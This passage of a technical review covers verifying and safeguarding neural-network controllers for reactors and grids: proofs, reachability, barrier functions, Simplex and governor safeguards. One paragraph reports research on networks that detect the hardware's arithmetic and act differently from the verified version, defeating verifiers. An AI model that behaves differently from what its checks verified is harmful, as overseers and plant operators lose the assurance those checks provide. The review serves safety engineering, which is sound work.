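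Verification can also find errors that an accuracy score does not show. The network that classified states of a 14-bus grid as safe or unsafe was 99.8 per cent accurate, but calling every state unsafe would have been 99.0 per cent accurate. The solver found a safe state that the network classified correctly but wrongly called unsafe when each input changed by half a per cent. That error is cautious, but a verifier can search in the same way for unsafe states that the network calls safe.

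These networks only classify states. Networks for optimal power flow are closer to control, because they choose generator settings that meet demand cheaply while keeping voltages and line flows within limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest violations of these limits that such networks could cause on grids of up to 300 buses. The violations were up to ten times larger than the worst ones found by conventional methods, and they occurred at the edges of the training range. Training on a range wider than the operating range reduced them, which suggests that owners should collect training data from beyond the intended operating range.

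Giraud and colleagues extended this work to grids of up to 793 buses. They trained some networks in the usual way and others with an added penalty on the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out. On the largest grid, the usual network's voltages were outside the limits by at most 1 per cent of the nominal voltage in 5,000 test cases, but CROWN could not rule out a violation of 5,300 per cent. With the penalty, the worst violation in the test cases was 5 per cent, and the worst that CROWN could not rule out was 35 per cent. Training with the penalty took 28 hours instead of 20.

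The verified figures are upper bounds, and the verifier reached its time limit before it could tighten them fully. The true worst case for the improved network is therefore between 5 and 35 per cent, and the bound of 5,300 per cent probably reflects imprecise calculation more than real behaviour. Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operational limits for large networks of this kind. In practice, they calculated a bound for every limit but did not show that the networks stay within all of them. They accept that a possible voltage violation of 35 per cent may still be too large for widespread use.

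| Work | Grid | Hidden layers | Property | Result and running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 9 buses | 3 of 50 units | Region near zero output and demand always classified as safe | Solved in 473 s, or 2.1 s after pruning |
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 buses | 4 of 100 units | Region near zero output always classified as unsafe | No answer in 50 min, or 22 s after pruning |
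| Giraud and colleagues | 57 buses | 3 of 100 units | No line carries more than its limit | Proved for the network trained with the penalty, with a 100 s limit |
| Giraud and colleagues | 793 buses | 3 of 250 units | Every bus voltage stays within its limits | Violation of at most 35 per cent of nominal, with a 300 s limit |

The design of a network also affects what engineers can prove about it. Giraud and colleagues tried one design that chooses generator settings and leaves a conventional program to calculate the resulting voltages and line flows. That program repeats its calculation until the answer stops changing, which their verifier can't analyze, so they could prove limits only on the generators. Their other design predicts every voltage directly, so all the limits can be checked, but the bounds are looser and supply and demand don't quite balance. An owner who wants a proof should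 therefore consider what can be verified when choosing the network's outputs.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) applies worst-case analysis to neural networks that decide which power lines to switch, and measures harm by the amount of unserved demand. All these results concern a single decision, but a voltage controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the measurements it receives next.

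### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis follows a set of possible plant states through time. The analyst starts with all the states the plant might be in and bounds the commands the network could give. The analyst then uses the plant model to compute a set containing every state those commands could lead to, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the analyst has proved that the control loop is safe for the period analyzed. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) is an early demonstration of alternating between network and plant in this way.

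The bounds can grow at every step. Suppose x is the power's deviation from its set point, the controller commands u = −x/2, and the next deviation is x + u. The deviation halves at each step, so a deviation of up to 1 shrinks to below 0.001 after ten steps. But an analysis that keeps only ranges adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range for the deviation is about −58 to 58. Practical tools avoid much of this growth by recording how u depends on x.

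The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 problems. None of the controllers had more than about 1,000 units.

| Problem | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 5 layers of 20 units | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Small drone reaches and holds a height within 5 s | 3 layers of 64 units | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min, but JuliaReach could not |
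| Cart balances a pole, with 50 commands a second for 10 s | Not stated | Only CORA proved it, for a starting range 40 per cent as wide, in 227 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking, for 40 s | 2 layers of 256 units | No tool proved it for the full starting range |

The drone's controller has fewer than 200 units, so the difficulty comes mainly from the control loop rather than the network's size. The cart problem involves 500 commands, whereas a load-following controller that acts ten times a second would issue 6,000 during a ten-minute disturbance. Its owner therefore can't assume that these tools could verify the controller over the whole disturbance.

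The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In one problem, a robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Certificates that cover any length of time

Engineers don't have to follow the plant through every step if they can find a set of states that it never leaves. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) calls this property forward invariance, meaning that from any state in the set, the next state is also in the set. If the set contains every allowed starting state and no state above 105 per cent power, the plant will not exceed that limit for as long as it behaves like the model. Engineers then need to check only one step, but they must check it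 from every state in the set.

A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function B that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. Barrier functions can also filter a controller's commands while it runs. A Lyapunov function V proves that the plant settles at the target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. In the example above, V = x² works because halving x divides V by four, and B = x² − 1 proves that a deviation starting between −1 and 1 stays there.

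If a plant is too complicated for anyone to write down a suitable function, developers can train a second network to act as the certificate. They then join the controller, the plant model and the certificate into one network and give it to an ordinary verifier. If training produces a bad certificate, the verifier will reject it.

Kaulen and colleagues describe two sets of competition problems built this way. One has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier must check the certificate over the whole bounded range of states. The other concerns a small drone with six state variables. Its proposers replaced the drone's equations with a small trained network so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLU units.

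*Differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for systems that combine continuous motion with computer decisions, offers another way to prove safety over unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) first uses the logic to prove that any controller whose commands meet certain conditions is safe. A network verifier then only has to show that the network meets those conditions to complete the proof for the control loop.

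### Applying the methods to reactors

Published examples are much scarcer for reactors than for grids, but one comes from fusion research. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tests Marabou, a network verifier, on networks that calculate how magnetic fields hold the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. These networks estimate the plasma's state and don't control it, but the paper presents verification as a requirement before networks are used for tokamak control.

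For the load-following controller, proofs about single commands look achievable now because the network is small and the requirements on its commands are simple inequalities. Proving that the 105 per cent limit holds is much harder. A standard simplified reactor model tracks power, six groups of atoms that release delayed neutrons, and the temperatures of the fuel and coolant. Adding the rod position makes ten variables, whereas the competition's certificate problems have at most six. Treating the six groups as one would reduce the total to five, but the owner would have to justify that approximation.

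### The plant model behind the proof

A closed-loop proof relies on a plant model, so any error the model inherits from the simulator carries over into the proof's conclusions about the real reactor. In the deviation example, if the real rod were more than four times as strong as the model assumes, the power would swing more and more widely, even though the proof would still be correct for the modeled reactor.

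Seemingly minor assumptions can also change the result. Sasaki and colleagues included a pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant between updates. Three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its target range on time. The fourth, immrax, treated the controller as responding continuously and found a case where the pendulum doesn't reach the range on time. Each result was correct under its own assumption. A reactor owner therefore needs to model the delay in the instruments and the rod drive as carefully as the physics.

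Verification researchers usually respond by proving the property for a range of models. If the rod's real strength is between 80 and 120 per cent of its modelled value, each step multiplies the deviation by a number between 0.4 and 0.6. The power still settles, so one proof covers every plant in that range. The same approach can cover the drone problem's substitute network if someone can bound how far it departs from the true equations. However, a wider range makes a proof harder to find, and the owner still needs plant measurements to show that the real value lies within the range.

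### Properties nobody wrote down

The two-unit controller provably never exceeds its speed limit, but it is a bad controller. Its formula gives the same answer when r changes sign, so the controller responds to rising power exactly as it does to falling power. When power is on target and rising as fast as possible, e is 0 and r is 1, and the controller withdraws the rod at one millimetre per second. A proof that u never exceeds 3 would not reveal this, because it does not check whether the rod moves in the right direction.

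*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods require a precise definition of correctness, and that anyone who had one would probably not need a neural network. This is less of a problem for a reactor controller, because the owner can define the dangerous outcomes without defining the best rod movement. A natural set of properties to prove is that the controller does not take the unsafe control actions identified in a hazard analysis, such as withdrawing the rod when power is on target and rising. The proofs can, however, cover only the hazards that the analysts thought of.

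The property must also refer to the plant, not just to the network's labels. On the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis proved that their pruned network classifies a certain region as safe. That region was slightly larger than the truly safe one, so the network misclassifies part of it. They could detect this error only because they had calculated the truly safe region separately.

### Differences between the verified and the installed network

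Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in different orders can therefore produce different outputs.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point rounding could make two verifiers give false proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on the installed hardware. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They conclude that proofs about exact arithmetic don't guarantee the safety of the installed network, and that stronger proofs would take much more computing.

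A developer is very unlikely to produce a network like that by accident, so this attack is mainly a reason to control who can alter the training software and the weights. Ordinary rounding is easier to manage, because an engineer can calculate the largest rounding error for a small network and prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 2.99 instead of 3. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* proposes verifying the program itself, including its rounding. This suits a reactor controller, whose short program can do its arithmetic in a fixed order on known hardware.

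Rounding affected the 2025 competition too. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within one millionth of a violation, the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and doesn't offer real proofs, but the count for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. The winning tool had none under either rule.

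### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claim that none exists is much harder to confirm. One set of competition problems therefore contains only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that claims to prove one of them probably has a bug.

A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit controller, the proof would list the two halves of the range and the bounds on each unit, and the checker would only need to confirm that the halves cover the range and that 2 + 1 is no more than 3. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites work on certified proof checkers, which have themselves been mathematically proved correct. The competition doesn't yet require tools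 to produce checkable proofs, though its organisers have made this a long-term goal. Until such proofs are routine, an owner can run two verifiers built on different methods and investigate any disagreement.

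## Limiting the controller with independent safeguards

Proofs about a reactor controller mostly cover one command at a time, so they don't establish what happens over a whole disturbance. An owner can reduce the remaining risk with a run-time safeguard, a simpler component that approves, corrects or replaces each of the learned controller's commands before it reaches the plant. Engineers verify the safeguard by ordinary methods and treat the learned controller as untrusted, in line with the nuclear regulators' advice to bound an AI component's outputs.

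The protection system already backs up the controller, but it can only scram the reactor. A controller that caused a scram every week would be useless even if every scram worked. A separate safeguard can correct most bad commands while the reactor keeps running.

Developers can't get the same effect as an independent safeguard by adding a penalty to the reward. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a further round of training for simulated teams of aircraft raised the share of successful runs from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but also raised the share with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The control software treated separation between aircraft as one objective among several, so it could accept more collisions in exchange for more successes.

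### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to the late 1990s, lets a plant use an unverified controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, normally runs the plant and needs no guarantees. A high-assurance backup controller may perform worse but keeps the plant stable and safe. A decision module monitors the plant's state and the proposed actions, and switches to the backup when it detects an unsafe one.

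*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. For load following, it could be a proportional-integral loop that lowers power to 80 per cent and holds it there. The plant would miss its schedule but stay within its limits.

Choosing the moment to switch is harder. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. An admissible state is also recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the plant within those limits from then on. The decision module must switch to the backup while the plant is still in a recoverable state, and the plant can leave the recoverable states well before it breaks a limit.

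Suppose power must stay below 110 per cent, a looser limit than the 105 per cent used so far. Power P is rising by r percentage points per second, and the backup can reduce that rate by at most 0.5 points per second every second. Power then keeps climbing for r/0.5 seconds and peaks at

peak = P + r² / (2 × 0.5) = P + r²

If power is at 104 per cent and rising by 2 points per second when the backup acts, it will peak at 108, below the limit of 110. If it is rising by 3 points per second, it will peak at 113, so the backup is already too late even though power is still below the limit.

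The module also has to allow for changes between its checks. A common technique is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible change multiplied by the time between checks. If r never exceeds 3 and the learned controller can increase it by at most 0.5 each second, the predicted peak rises by at most

r + 2r × 0.5 = 3 + 3 = 6 points per second

With ten checks a second, the module has to allow for 0.6 points, so it should switch when P + r² exceeds 109.4. A simpler rule, such as switching at 108 per cent, would act too late when power is rising faster than about 1.4 points per second, and needlessly early when it is steady.

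Engineers differ on how much they need to prove about the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the backup and the decision module before use. Another approach makes no assumptions about the backup and checks its plans while the system is running. Before the plant carries out a learned command, a computer simulates that command followed by the backup's response. If the plant stays safe throughout the simulation, the command goes ahead and the computer stores the backup's plan. Otherwise, the plant follows the last stored plan, which the computer has already checked.

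*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

The first approach is easier to defend for a reactor because a proportional-integral backup is simple enough to analyse beforehand. The second needs a plant model that runs faster than real time and is accurate in states that operators may never have seen. Reachability analysis can improve the run-time check by covering a range of possible futures instead of just one, but it has to finish within the control cycle.

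The owner also needs a rule for handing control back. If the learned controller takes over again as soon as the state is recoverable, it may repeat its mistake and leave the plant alternating between two controllers.

### Reference governors

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely. A reference governor makes a smaller correction by changing a set point before an ordinary control loop acts on it. It suits a plant where the learned controller chooses targets and proportional-integral loops move the equipment. The basic version calculates

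new set point = old set point + κ × (requested set point − old set point)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the governor accepts the request in full, and at 0 it keeps the old set point. It looks for the largest κ that keeps the plant within its limits.

Suppose the ordinary loop overshoots every change by a fifth of the change. Power is at 100 per cent and the learned controller requests 110. If the governor accepted the request, power would peak at 112. To keep the peak at or below 110, 100 + 1.2 × κ × 10 must be at most 110, so the governor sets κ to 0.83 and passes on a set point of 108.3. Once power has settled there, the governor can allow a further rise.

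A real governor finds the peak with a model of the plant and its control loops. It works with the set

O = all pairs of plant state and constant set point for which every predicted output stays within its limits

and accepts only changes that leave the plant in this set. In theory the prediction runs forever, but in practice it stops after a suitably long time.

In *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm*, Dave, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a governor at Argonne National Laboratory on a simulated loop of molten salt, a possible reactor coolant. A heat exchanger transferred heat from this salt to a second salt. The governor adjusted the set points for the second salt's flow and the first salt's temperature as it entered the exchanger. It had to keep the first salt's outlet temperature at or below 586.85°C and the second's at or above 512.85°C.

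The test used a load-following schedule that would have broken both temperature limits without the governor. With the governor on, both temperatures stayed within their limits. The lower limit was then moved by 2°C over 800 seconds while the loop was running. The governor kept the temperature within the limit even as the limit rose, which was harder because a set point that was acceptable a moment earlier could now cause a violation. An owner could use moving limits to protect equipment as it wears out.

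Dave and colleagues used a version called a command governor, which chooses each set point separately. With a single κ, both set points would be held back even if only one temperature were at risk of violating its limit. The governor is added to existing control loops, so an operator can switch it off and still run the plant. At an unattended plant, someone could use that switch to defeat the safeguard, so the owner has to control access to it.

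The test is good evidence that the calculation works, but weaker evidence about a reactor because it included neither sensor noise nor a nuclear reaction. Dave and colleagues left both for later work. Like a neural network, the governor's own model was fitted to data, in this case from simulations, though engineers can inspect it more easily because it consists of a few matrices. The data included a run that crossed both temperature limits. No owner would cross those limits in a real plant to collect data, so the model would have to depend on a simulator or extrapolate in the region where the governor matters most.

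### Control barrier functions

A barrier-function filter corrects the command itself. It uses a function h that is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it, which reverses the signs used for barrier certificates in the previous section. The filter lets h fall, but only slowly, and more slowly as it nears zero. In continuous time the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. At the limit, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. For a controller that acts in steps, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a setting s between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the margin a single step may use up:

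h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

Of the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's output. If that output already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

In the power example, h = 110 − P, and s = 0.2 means that each step must keep at least 80 per cent of the margin. At 104 per cent power, h is 6, so the next value of h must be at least 4.8 and power may rise to at most 105.2. If the learned controller requests 106, the filter limits power to 105.2. If the controller keeps requesting more power, the next step may reach 106.16 and the one after that 106.93. After ten steps power is at most 109.36, and it never reaches 110. With s = 1, the filter would accept the request for 106 and would allow a jump straight to 110.

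To turn a power limit into a rod movement, the filter needs to know how strongly the rod affects power. Suppose the real rod is k times as strong as the model assumes. Each step then uses up as much as k times the permitted share of the margin:

h(next) = (1 − 0.2k) × h(now)

The margin stays positive as long as k is below 5, so the cautious setting tolerates a very poor estimate of the rod's strength, though it makes load following slower. With s = 1, any underestimate could take power over the limit.

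A steady disturbance, by contrast, can hold power above the 110 per cent limit. If an effect missing from the model adds 0.1 points per step and the controller keeps pushing power upwards, power settles at 110.5 per cent, where the reduction required by the filter cancels the drift. The owner can allow for this by setting the filter's limit to 109.5 per cent, provided someone knows how large the drift can be.

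The function 110 − P works only if the filter can stop a rise within one step. In the Simplex example power has momentum, so no rod command can keep a plant that is at 104 per cent and rising by 3 points per second from passing 110 per cent. The filter therefore needs a function that includes momentum, such as h = 110 − P − r² while power is rising. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) names finding a workable function and respecting the equipment's limits as the main challenges, and in this example they are the same problem. That problem is manageable with one limit and two variables, but *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes finding a single function for a complex system with many limits as a known challenge. One approach is to work out what would happen if a backup took over, as the power example does. *Designing Control Barrier Functions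 Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) develops functions from a backup in a similar way.

### NAMAC's coverage test and discrepancy checker

Filters and governors judge an action before the plant carries it out. NAMAC, the system of digital twins for EBR-II, also judges its recommendations afterwards, by comparing the plant's behaviour with its own forecast. Wang and colleagues combined this discrepancy checker with the coverage test described earlier, which estimates whether the current state resembles the training data:

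1. Before making a recommendation, NAMAC tests whether its diagnosis network covers the current state. If not, it chooses another network from a library.
2. After the operator has acted, the checker repeats the coverage test at set times. If the state is not covered, it treats the forecast as untrustworthy and calls for a scram.
3. If the state is covered, the checker compares the peak fuel temperature and a second quantity, which sensors measure directly, with their forecast values. If a difference exceeds its limit, the checker calls for a scram.

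Lin and colleagues averaged the differences over time in the original version. Wang and colleagues compare values at single moments, which catches a sudden departure sooner but makes the checker more sensitive to one noisy reading.

Wang and colleagues based the limits on expert judgement, for demonstration only. They gave each limit a 90 per cent chance of being right, the lowest figure for any assumption in the check.

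The demonstration described earlier shows how hard it is to choose a limit. With a forecast peak of 664.1°C and a diagnosis error of up to 13°C, a checker that had to catch every run passing the 685°C safety limit could allow a difference of at most

685 − 664.1 − 13 = 7.9°C

But in the successful run the simulated peak was 8.6°C below the forecast. With an accurate diagnosis at that moment, a checker that treated deviations in both directions alike would have called for a scram even though the fuel was cooler than expected. A looser limit for cool deviations would avoid this, but the checker would then miss some signs that the forecast is wrong.

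The checker would also have little time to notice a failed recommendation. Without any intervention, the fuel temperature peaked 53.5 seconds after the pump began to slow, and NAMAC used the first 10 seconds to collect data. That would have left the checker less than 44 seconds before the peak, and even less before the fuel passed its temperature limit. Lin and colleagues paused the simulator while NAMAC calculated, so their test doesn't show whether NAMAC would respond in time. They state that the checker detects the cases in which NAMAC wrongly predicts a safe outcome, but they tested those cases without the checker.

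The forecast and the check rely on networks trained with the same simulator, and both also depend on the same kind of diagnosis network. It supplies the starting temperature for the forecast and the later estimate that the checker treats as an observation. If the diagnosis network's estimates are 20°C too low throughout, the forecast and the later estimate may be too low by a similar amount, and the difference between them will look small. The directly measured quantity gives some protection, but only if the sensors work. Wang and colleagues assumed that something else would detect sensor failures, because NAMAC had no such function yet.

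### GURU's three tiers

GURU, a platform built by the company MSBAI, takes a stricter view of what may do the checking. In the words of Grosvenor and colleagues, an AI "must never decide what counts as safe". They apply the idea to a proposed microreactor with control drums, cylinders that absorb neutrons on one side and reflect them on the other, so that turning them changes the power. Their design divides authority between three tiers:

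| Tier | What it does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Learned models | Propose and rank drum movements | None over safety |
| Comparison with the live plant | Checks each proposal and its forecast against the current state | Can demote a proposal when forecast errors pass a threshold |
| Simplified physics model with certified error bounds | Checks each action against limits on reactivity, fuel temperature and cooling | Can veto any action |

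Good performance can't outweigh the veto, so a proposal that would follow the power schedule perfectly still fails if it would break one temperature limit. If the plant leaves its safe envelope, a conventional protective system takes over, and a human supervisor receives an alert and can intervene remotely.

Before a drum moves, the physics tier is meant to run about 100 variations of the planned action. The spread of results would show whether a small error in the plant's estimated state could make a safe action unsafe. At ten commands a second, 100 runs in sequence would have about a millisecond each, so the plant would need either a very simple model or many processors.

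The design addresses the weakness in NAMAC's checker by using one kind of model to propose actions and a different kind to decide on them. The division is less sharp in practice, because the prototype's physics model takes some of its coefficients from curves fitted to simulation results. The model also represents the core with a single temperature. These simplifications are standard, but someone still has to establish where they hold.

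Grosvenor and colleagues describe the veto at the drums as a research target, and their prototype demonstrates only a predictive controller that scores actions with the simplified model. They checked their detailed reactor code against published benchmarks. For example, it matched the measured multiplication factor of HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor, to within about 0.0006. This factor measures whether the chain reaction sustains itself. Like their other benchmarks, it concerns steady conditions, but a safeguard has to be accurate about power and temperature as they change. GURU's builders explain clearly how to divide authority, but they have not yet tested whether the division protects a reactor.

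### How safeguards fail

Every safeguard described so far depends on measurements. If the power detector reads three percentage points low, the barrier filter will hold the reading below 110 per cent while the real power approaches 113 per cent. The owner can lower the limit by the largest plausible detector error, but a failed detector may be wrong by far more. It helps to compare several detectors and to check them against the heat carried away by the coolant, which gives a slower but separate estimate of power. Like the protection system, the safeguard also needs its own detector.

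A safeguard that shares a computer with the controller can fail along with it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If they run under the same operating system as the learned controller, an operating system fault can stop them, and the last command may stay in force unchecked. The safeguard should have its own processor, and the rod drive should insert the rod if the signal is lost.

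Separate hardware doesn't protect against a software fault that both computers share, because the same conditions can trigger it in both. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2026 study prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which Liu and Ma identify shared software faults as the main cause of simultaneous failures in digital control equipment. The established remedy is a backup with a different design. A safeguard can also share the controller's errors if its limits come from the simulator that trained the controller, so the owner should check those limits against the plant.

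An oversensitive safeguard also causes problems. Suppose a checker that can trigger a scram runs once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. Over 525,600 checks a year, it would cause about 53 needless scrams. At a remote site, each might leave a settlement without power until someone arrived to restart the reactor. Each scram would also make the plant depend on its decay heat removal and wear its equipment through sudden temperature changes.

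Nuclear plants often reduce false alarms by using three measuring channels and acting only when at least two agree. If the three channels err independently, the false alarm rate falls from one in 10,000 to about three in 100 million, or one needless scram in roughly 60 years. But voting doesn't prevent false alarms that have the same cause on every channel. For example, after refuelling, the reactor may run in a state that is safe but absent from the training data, and the coverage test would reject it on all three channels.

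A safeguard that responds in stages causes fewer unnecessary shutdowns. It can leave commands alone in normal operation, correct them near a limit, switch to the backup if corrections fail, and trigger a scram only when the backup can't recover. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* develops a filter that is guaranteed not to alter the existing controller's actions within a specified normal region. An owner could add such a filter without disrupting a control system that already works well. The protection system should still be able to act on its own at any stage, as it could in the PUR-1 experiment.

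### Grids and the missing safe state

A reactor safeguard can always fall back on a scram, or emergency shutdown. Cetiner and Ramuhalli expect that autonomous microreactors will most likely need a high degree of passive safety to win regulatory acceptance, which would make the shutdown less dependent on working equipment. A grid has no such fallback. Its supply and demand must match continuously, so switching off even part of it changes conditions everywhere else.

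If three parallel power lines each carry 300 megawatts and have a limit of 400, the failure of one overloads the other two with 450 each. A safeguard that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line, but the last one then has 900 megawatts to carry and must disconnect too. Everyone supplied through these lines loses power, even though each disconnection followed the rule for that line. Generators can fail in the same way. Disconnecting one to protect it leaves a shortage of power, which lowers the grid's frequency and may push other generators past their limits.

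Barrier functions can still help with ordinary control. *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security* (2023) describes how to use one for frequency control in a microgrid, a small local grid. If the frequency f has to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50, a suitable function is

h = 0.25 − (f − 50)²

When frequency falls towards 49.5 Hz, the filter makes a battery deliver more power than the learned controller requested. Once the battery is empty or at full output, there may be no command that satisfies the condition, and the remaining option is to disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply. A better function would include the energy left in the battery, as the reactor function included momentum, so that the filter starts saving charge before the battery runs short. That requires forecasting demand and sunshine, which is much less certain than predicting the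 motion of a control rod.

A grid may also have thousands of safeguards, each acting only on local information. If every battery in a region uses the same software and switches to its backup at the same grid frequency, the grid experiences one very large change instead of many small ones. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* offers a partial solution. It derives each component's switching rule from stated assumptions about its surroundings, and each component in turn guarantees some behaviour that its neighbours can rely on. For example, a battery might guarantee never to change its output by more than a certain amount per second. On a real grid, though, some of the neighbours are households and factories that provide no such guarantees.

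Choosing a backup is also harder for a grid controller. Holding the last setting may be safe for a few minutes at midday, but not through sunset, when solar output disappears and demand rises. The conventional voltage controller suggested earlier can serve as a backup for longer if it can handle the conditions that made the owner want a learned controller. Simplex is attractive because the backup can be much simpler than the controller it replaces, but that advantage may be small on a grid.

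### Proving the safeguard's own software

All these designs assume that the safeguard's program is correct. The barrier filter in the power example needs only one line of logic, which takes the smaller of the requested power and a cap of P + 0.2 × (110 − P). Suppose a programmer writes this as "if the request exceeds the cap, use the cap", and a faulty detector sends a value that the computer stores as "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, that comparison is false, so the program passes on the request unchanged. Tests with ordinary readings would not reveal the fault, but an attempt to prove the program correct for every possible input would fail at this one.

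Such proofs have been rare because they required years of expert effort. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this. A language model can write the proof, and its mistakes don't matter because a proof checker of the kind described earlier rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. This avoids the circularity of relying on one AI system to check another.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports much of the prediction. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Anthropic's Claude model to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proving properties of compiled code is particularly useful for a safeguard because the compiler cannot introduce an error after the proof.

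The proofs are narrower than a reactor would need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they show programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes. The faulty filter could still be proved never to crash, because passing on a dangerous request is not a crash. An engineer could fix this by adding an assertion (a condition the program checks as it runs) that the output never exceeds the cap. The proof would then have to cover that condition too.

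The proofs also rely on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The limit on input size hardly matters for a safeguard, which reads only a few numbers, but the safeguard's owner would need an equally careful model of the plant's own processor and operating system. The owner would also have to prove that the program finishes within each control cycle.

Easier proofs may help only modestly with a one-line filter, which engineers could already verify by hand. They matter more for governors that solve an optimisation problem at every step and for decision modules that simulate the plant, because their code is long enough for serious faults to go unnoticed. An owner who could verify that code might choose a safeguard that intervenes less often. The owner would still have to check temperature limits and detector readings against the plant itself, because the proof would not protect the plant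 from a wrong limit or a detector that reads three points low.

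## Testing the controller in simulation and on real equipment

Developers have to run the controller as well as prove theorems about its network, because the proofs can't reveal a drifting detector or a sticking rod drive. They usually run it in stages, adding real equipment as their evidence grows.

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The controller only | Behaviour in thousands of disturbances, including accidents | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
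| Hardware in the loop | The controller's computer and perhaps some plant equipment, connected to a simulated reactor | Effects of delays, lost messages and computer faults | How a real reactor responds |
| Subcritical pile | Neutrons, detectors and moving rods | Whether the controller copes with real measurements | Control of a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Research reactor | A self-sustaining chain reaction, usually at low power | Control of real reactor power | Effects of a power plant's heat, pressure and machinery |
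| Restricted operation | The plant itself | Performance in ordinary service | Rare events, and behaviour outside the restrictions |

Later stages of testing add to the earlier ones rather than replace them. Engineers can put the controller through thousands of accidents only in a simulator, and they need real equipment to check whether the simulator is accurate.

### A load-following test in simulation

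Much of the published work on learned reactor control stops at simulation, including *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025). In *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, Ibrahim and Lim (2025) tried to turn such a simulation into evidence for a regulator. Their controller follows the load by adjusting the valve that admits steam to the turbine, without moving the control rods.

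The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning for up to 15 million steps and compared it with two conventional controllers. One used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which extends the proportional-integral rule with a term for how fast the error is changing. The other used fuzzy logic, a set of written if-then rules with graded conditions. An optimisation program tuned both, which makes the comparison fairer than usual, because most earlier studies used a default PID controller or no comparison controller.

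Each controller faced eight fixed scenarios, including a sudden rise in load, sensor noise and a series of faults. It had to pass four gates in every one:

- It spends no time in an unsafe state.
- Its severity score, which combines frequency error, valve movement and overspeed, is at most 1.
- Its load-following score is at least 0.90. For a load change of 100 megawatts, this allows an average miss of about 10 megawatts.
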